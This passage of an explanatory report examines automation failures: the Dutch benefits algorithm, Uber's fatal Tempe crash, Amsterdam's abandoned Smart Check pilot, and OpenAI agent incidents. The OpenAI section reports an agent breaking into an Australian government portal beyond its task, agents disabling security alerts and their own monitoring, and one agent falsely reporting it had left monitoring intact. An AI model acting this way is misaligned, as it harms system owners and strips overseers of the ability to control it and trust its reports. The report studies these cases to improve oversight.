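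One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports. A self-learning model can make such a pattern worse. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 10% of each group's applications contain a mistake. If officials check 20% of the first group's applications and 5% of the second's, they will find 200 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, it will learn that the first group makes four times as many mistakes. An organisation can prevent this by also checking a random sample of applications, whatever their scores.

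The consequences of a mistake were also far too severe. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share could have to repay the whole year's benefit. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, tens of thousands of parents had to repay large sums, and some debts reached six figures. The authority suspended their benefits. Many fell into poverty, couples separated and some people died by suicide.

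These harms had several causes. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the affair. A fairer model would have selected different families, but those families would have faced the same repayment rule. An organisation therefore needs to assess both how the model selects people and what happens to them afterwards.

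The tax authority was also under pressure to be tough. In 2013 the press reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to claim benefits. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that this coverage had exaggerated a more complicated problem and helped push the authority towards harsher treatment (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman publicly recommended compensation that August. The authority did not follow the memo's advice, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who helped expose the affair, told Politico there had been a "total lack of checks and balances" within every organisation involved.

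The government later offered affected parents at least €30,000 each and promised an algorithm regulator within the data protection authority. But the authority found that Dutch public bodies, including municipalities and the police, were still using discriminatory algorithms throughout 2023, according to The Parliament's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

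### The Tempe crash: removing a second person from the car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car with a human operator on the loop hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not taken jaywalking into account, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. At about 70 km/h, the car travels some 23 metres in that time, and a driver may need that long just to react.

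Uber had turned off the system's emergency braking to prevent erratic driving and relied on the operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert the operator (METRO Magazine, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings). Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB told the US Senate that this removed a layer of safety (NTSB, 2019).

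Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one at the wheel and one who recorded how the software performed. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. The company had seen the second person's job as handling data, not safety, but someone in the passenger seat is likely to notice when the driver looks at a phone. Before removing anyone from a process, an organisation should find out which mistakes that person catches informally.

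The operator in Tempe was watching a television show on a phone, according to the police. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Reviewing a random half-hour from each operator every week might have revealed the habit.

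The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that this misplaces the blame. The operator had already driven the same route 72 times without trouble, and Green considers a loss of vigilance inevitable on such a route. The experiments on rare errors support much of his argument, although the operator was streaming a show, which goes beyond letting one's mind wander. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

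Uber had reasons to keep testing. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that the team had been preparing a demonstration for the chief executive, and that the cars had been struggling to drive 13 miles without human intervention. Five days before the crash, a manager had emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that some operators were poorly trained. According to the news site The Information, he also wanted two people back in each car.

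After the crash, Uber suspended testing in all four of its test cities. About 300 people lost their jobs when it left Arizona, and it hired a former NTSB chairman to advise on safety, KQED reported. When it returned to public roads that December, each car had two operators and a system that monitored their attention in real time, and Volvo's automatic braking stayed on. No outside body had made Uber justify its earlier move to one operator. The NTSB also wanted federal regulators to review test programmes before they put cars on public roads, according to Automotive Fleet.

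### Smart Check: a pilot that ended the project

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the benefits affair when it developed Smart Check, a tool to help decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. In its public register, the city describes a model that was trained on historical data and uses 15 data points. An employee checked the applications the model selected. The city said it would decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

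The city wanted to avoid wrongly flagging applicants from some groups more often than others. In early tests, the model was biased against migrants and men, according to an investigation by MIT Technology Review (2025), the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The developers changed the weight the model gave to different training cases, and the bias became much smaller. In 2023 the city began a pilot on real applications.

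The bias returned, but this time the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. According to the investigation as republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective and stopped the project.

The pilot shows how a staged rollout should work. The city said what the pilot was for, tested the tool on new applications, compared it with the existing process and accepted a disappointing result. It had already spent several years and several hundred thousand euros on the tool, which must have made stopping difficult. It also gave journalists data from the pilot and several versions of the model so they could check the city's conclusions.

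The size of such a pilot limits the differences it can detect. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 15% of honest women and 10% of honest men. With 200 honest applicants of each sex, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 11.5 percentage points, so the city could not rule out chance. With 400 of each, it runs from 0.4 to 9.6 points. Comparing more groups also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 40% with ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level. An organisation therefore needs to decide before the pilot which groups to compare and how large a difference it will accept.

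Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check before the pilot because it objected to treating applicants as potential fraudsters. Accuracy testing cannot resolve that objection. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, a study of Rotterdam's risk-scoring system, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have identified the system's bias before using it by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare policy.

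The critics are right that Amsterdam had to decide whether to score welfare applicants at all before asking how well a model could do it. A pilot on real applications can also lead to unnecessary investigations of honest people. The city could have reduced that risk by running a silent trial first. The trial would have shown whether the model flagged women more often, but not whether each flag was wrong, because caseworkers would not have investigated every flagged applicant. Examining the categories alone might also have missed a bias that changed direction between the tests and the pilot.

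When Amsterdam ended the project, caseworkers continued to decide welfare applications. The Digital Speaker's commentary *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says their decisions were similarly biased. If so, the city avoided a bad tool but still has to improve the process the tool was meant to replace.

### OpenAI's agents: what counts as permission

In June 2026 an agent running internally at OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

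Nobody had approved the break-in. A request to research a subject does not include permission to enter a closed system, and OpenAI could not have given that permission because the system belonged to someone else. An organisation that uses agents needs to write both limits into its approval rules. Otherwise, an employee might think that approving a task also approves whatever the agent does to complete it.

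Notification was slow at nearly every step. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, but did not contact Services Australia until 10 September. The team emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after it happened.

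A direct call to the agency's security team would have saved a day or two, whereas OpenAI's delay after recording the breach lasted at least four weeks. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident of this kind. An organisation should agree with its AI suppliers in advance who will contact whom, how, and within how many hours, and then test that the message arrives.

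OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Earlier that month it had introduced a voluntary system for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to fine AI companies that do not quickly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it is not clear whether OpenAI broke any Australian law.

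Two later incidents involved agents that had instructions from a person but read too much into them. On 3 October an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a case OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match an example, then falsely told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour and is still investigating.

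A person would normally understand that "don't send messages" applied only to the search. For agents, an approval should name the action, the system it applies to and when it expires. CodeBuddy's permission to edit files, for example, ends with the session. An instruction that does not mention monitoring should never count as permission to change it, and the monitoring should run under an account the agent cannot control. Staff should check the monitoring settings directly, because an agent's report that it has left them alone is unreliable.

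### Warnings, pressure and the power to stop

In most of these cases, somebody had noticed a problem long before the organisation acted on it.

| Case | Early warning | Pressure to continue | Who could have stopped it | Time until it stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice in November 2014 | Expected budget savings | Ministers and senior officials | Five years |
| Dutch benefits affair | Internal legal memo in March 2017 | Public and political anger about fraud | The tax authority's managers and ministers | Nearly four years until the government resigned |
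| Tempe | Manager's email on 13 March 2018 | Slow progress and a planned demonstration | Uber's executives | Testing stopped after the crash five days later |
| Smart Check | Bias in tests before the pilot | Years of work already done | The city government | The model changed before the pilot, and the project ended soon after it |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach | Internal record by 12 August 2026 | Competition to develop more capable models | OpenAI | Notification after at least four weeks, apology after nearly seven |

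These times measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the organisations. Uber's looks short because someone died five days after the email, and we do not know whether its executives would otherwise have acted on it. The two welfare scandals lasted for years partly because they harmed families one at a time and people in debt struggled to make officials listen.

The people who received the warnings often had the most to lose by acting on them. Human Services had proposed Robodebt, and the budget already included its savings, so stopping it would have left a shortfall. A warning should therefore also go to someone who does not depend on the project's success, such as an internal auditor. That person needs the power to suspend the project, or at least a right to a written answer by a fixed date. If the Department of Social Services had been required to send its 2014 legal advice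 to such a person, the scheme would have been much harder to launch.

Delay can be expensive even when each mistake is small. Robodebt's A$750 million, spread evenly over four years, comes to more than A$15 million a month, and a tiny fraction of that would have paid for an independent legal opinion.

Uber's return with two operators and active monitoring is a reasonable model for redesign after a failure because it fixed the weaknesses the crash had exposed. Redesign is easier when problems are found early, as at Penda Health, where a silent comparison group showed within weeks that the tool was having little effect.

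### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Warnings look clearer once people know what happened next. Suppose ten of 1,000 automation projects end in disaster, and staff gave serious warnings about eight of them. An inquiry into any of those eight would probably conclude that managers ignored an obvious danger. But if staff also gave serious warnings about 100 of the other 990 projects, only eight of the 108 projects with warnings, or about 7%, ended in disaster.

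A manager who cancelled every project after a warning would therefore cancel 100 that would have done no serious harm. Ignoring warnings is still not justified, because a manager can investigate without cancelling anything. If checking a warning takes two weeks, finding the eight dangerous projects would take 216 weeks of work. That is well worth it if each of those projects would otherwise harm thousands of people, but perhaps not for a tool that schedules meetings.

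Hindsight also makes it easy to blame the last person who could have acted. Investigators in Tempe knew exactly when the operator should have looked up, but the operator could not have known that the 73rd trip would be different. It is fairer and more useful for redesign to ask what a typical person in that seat would have done after 72 uneventful trips.

The choice of cases is biased too. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, not into plans that an official quietly dropped after reading the legal advice. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes its survey of several countries as covering "a decade of harmful state practices", so its cases cannot show what share of risk-scoring systems cause harm. Similarly, the Tempe crash alone cannot show how much more dangerous one operator is than two. Investigators would need to compare accident rates across many test programmes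 with one operator and many with two.

The number of known incidents depends on who looks for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of training and test runs. A company that never searches its old logs will report fewer incidents, but its agents may not be any safer.

Smart Check is unusual because the city stopped it before it became a scandal and the public can still study it. Other organisations could add to this evidence by publishing short accounts of the AI projects they abandon, including what they tested and why they stopped. Staff can also write down their concerns and predictions before each stage of a rollout. After a failure, reviewers can then see what people knew at the time and compare those notes with those from projects that went well.
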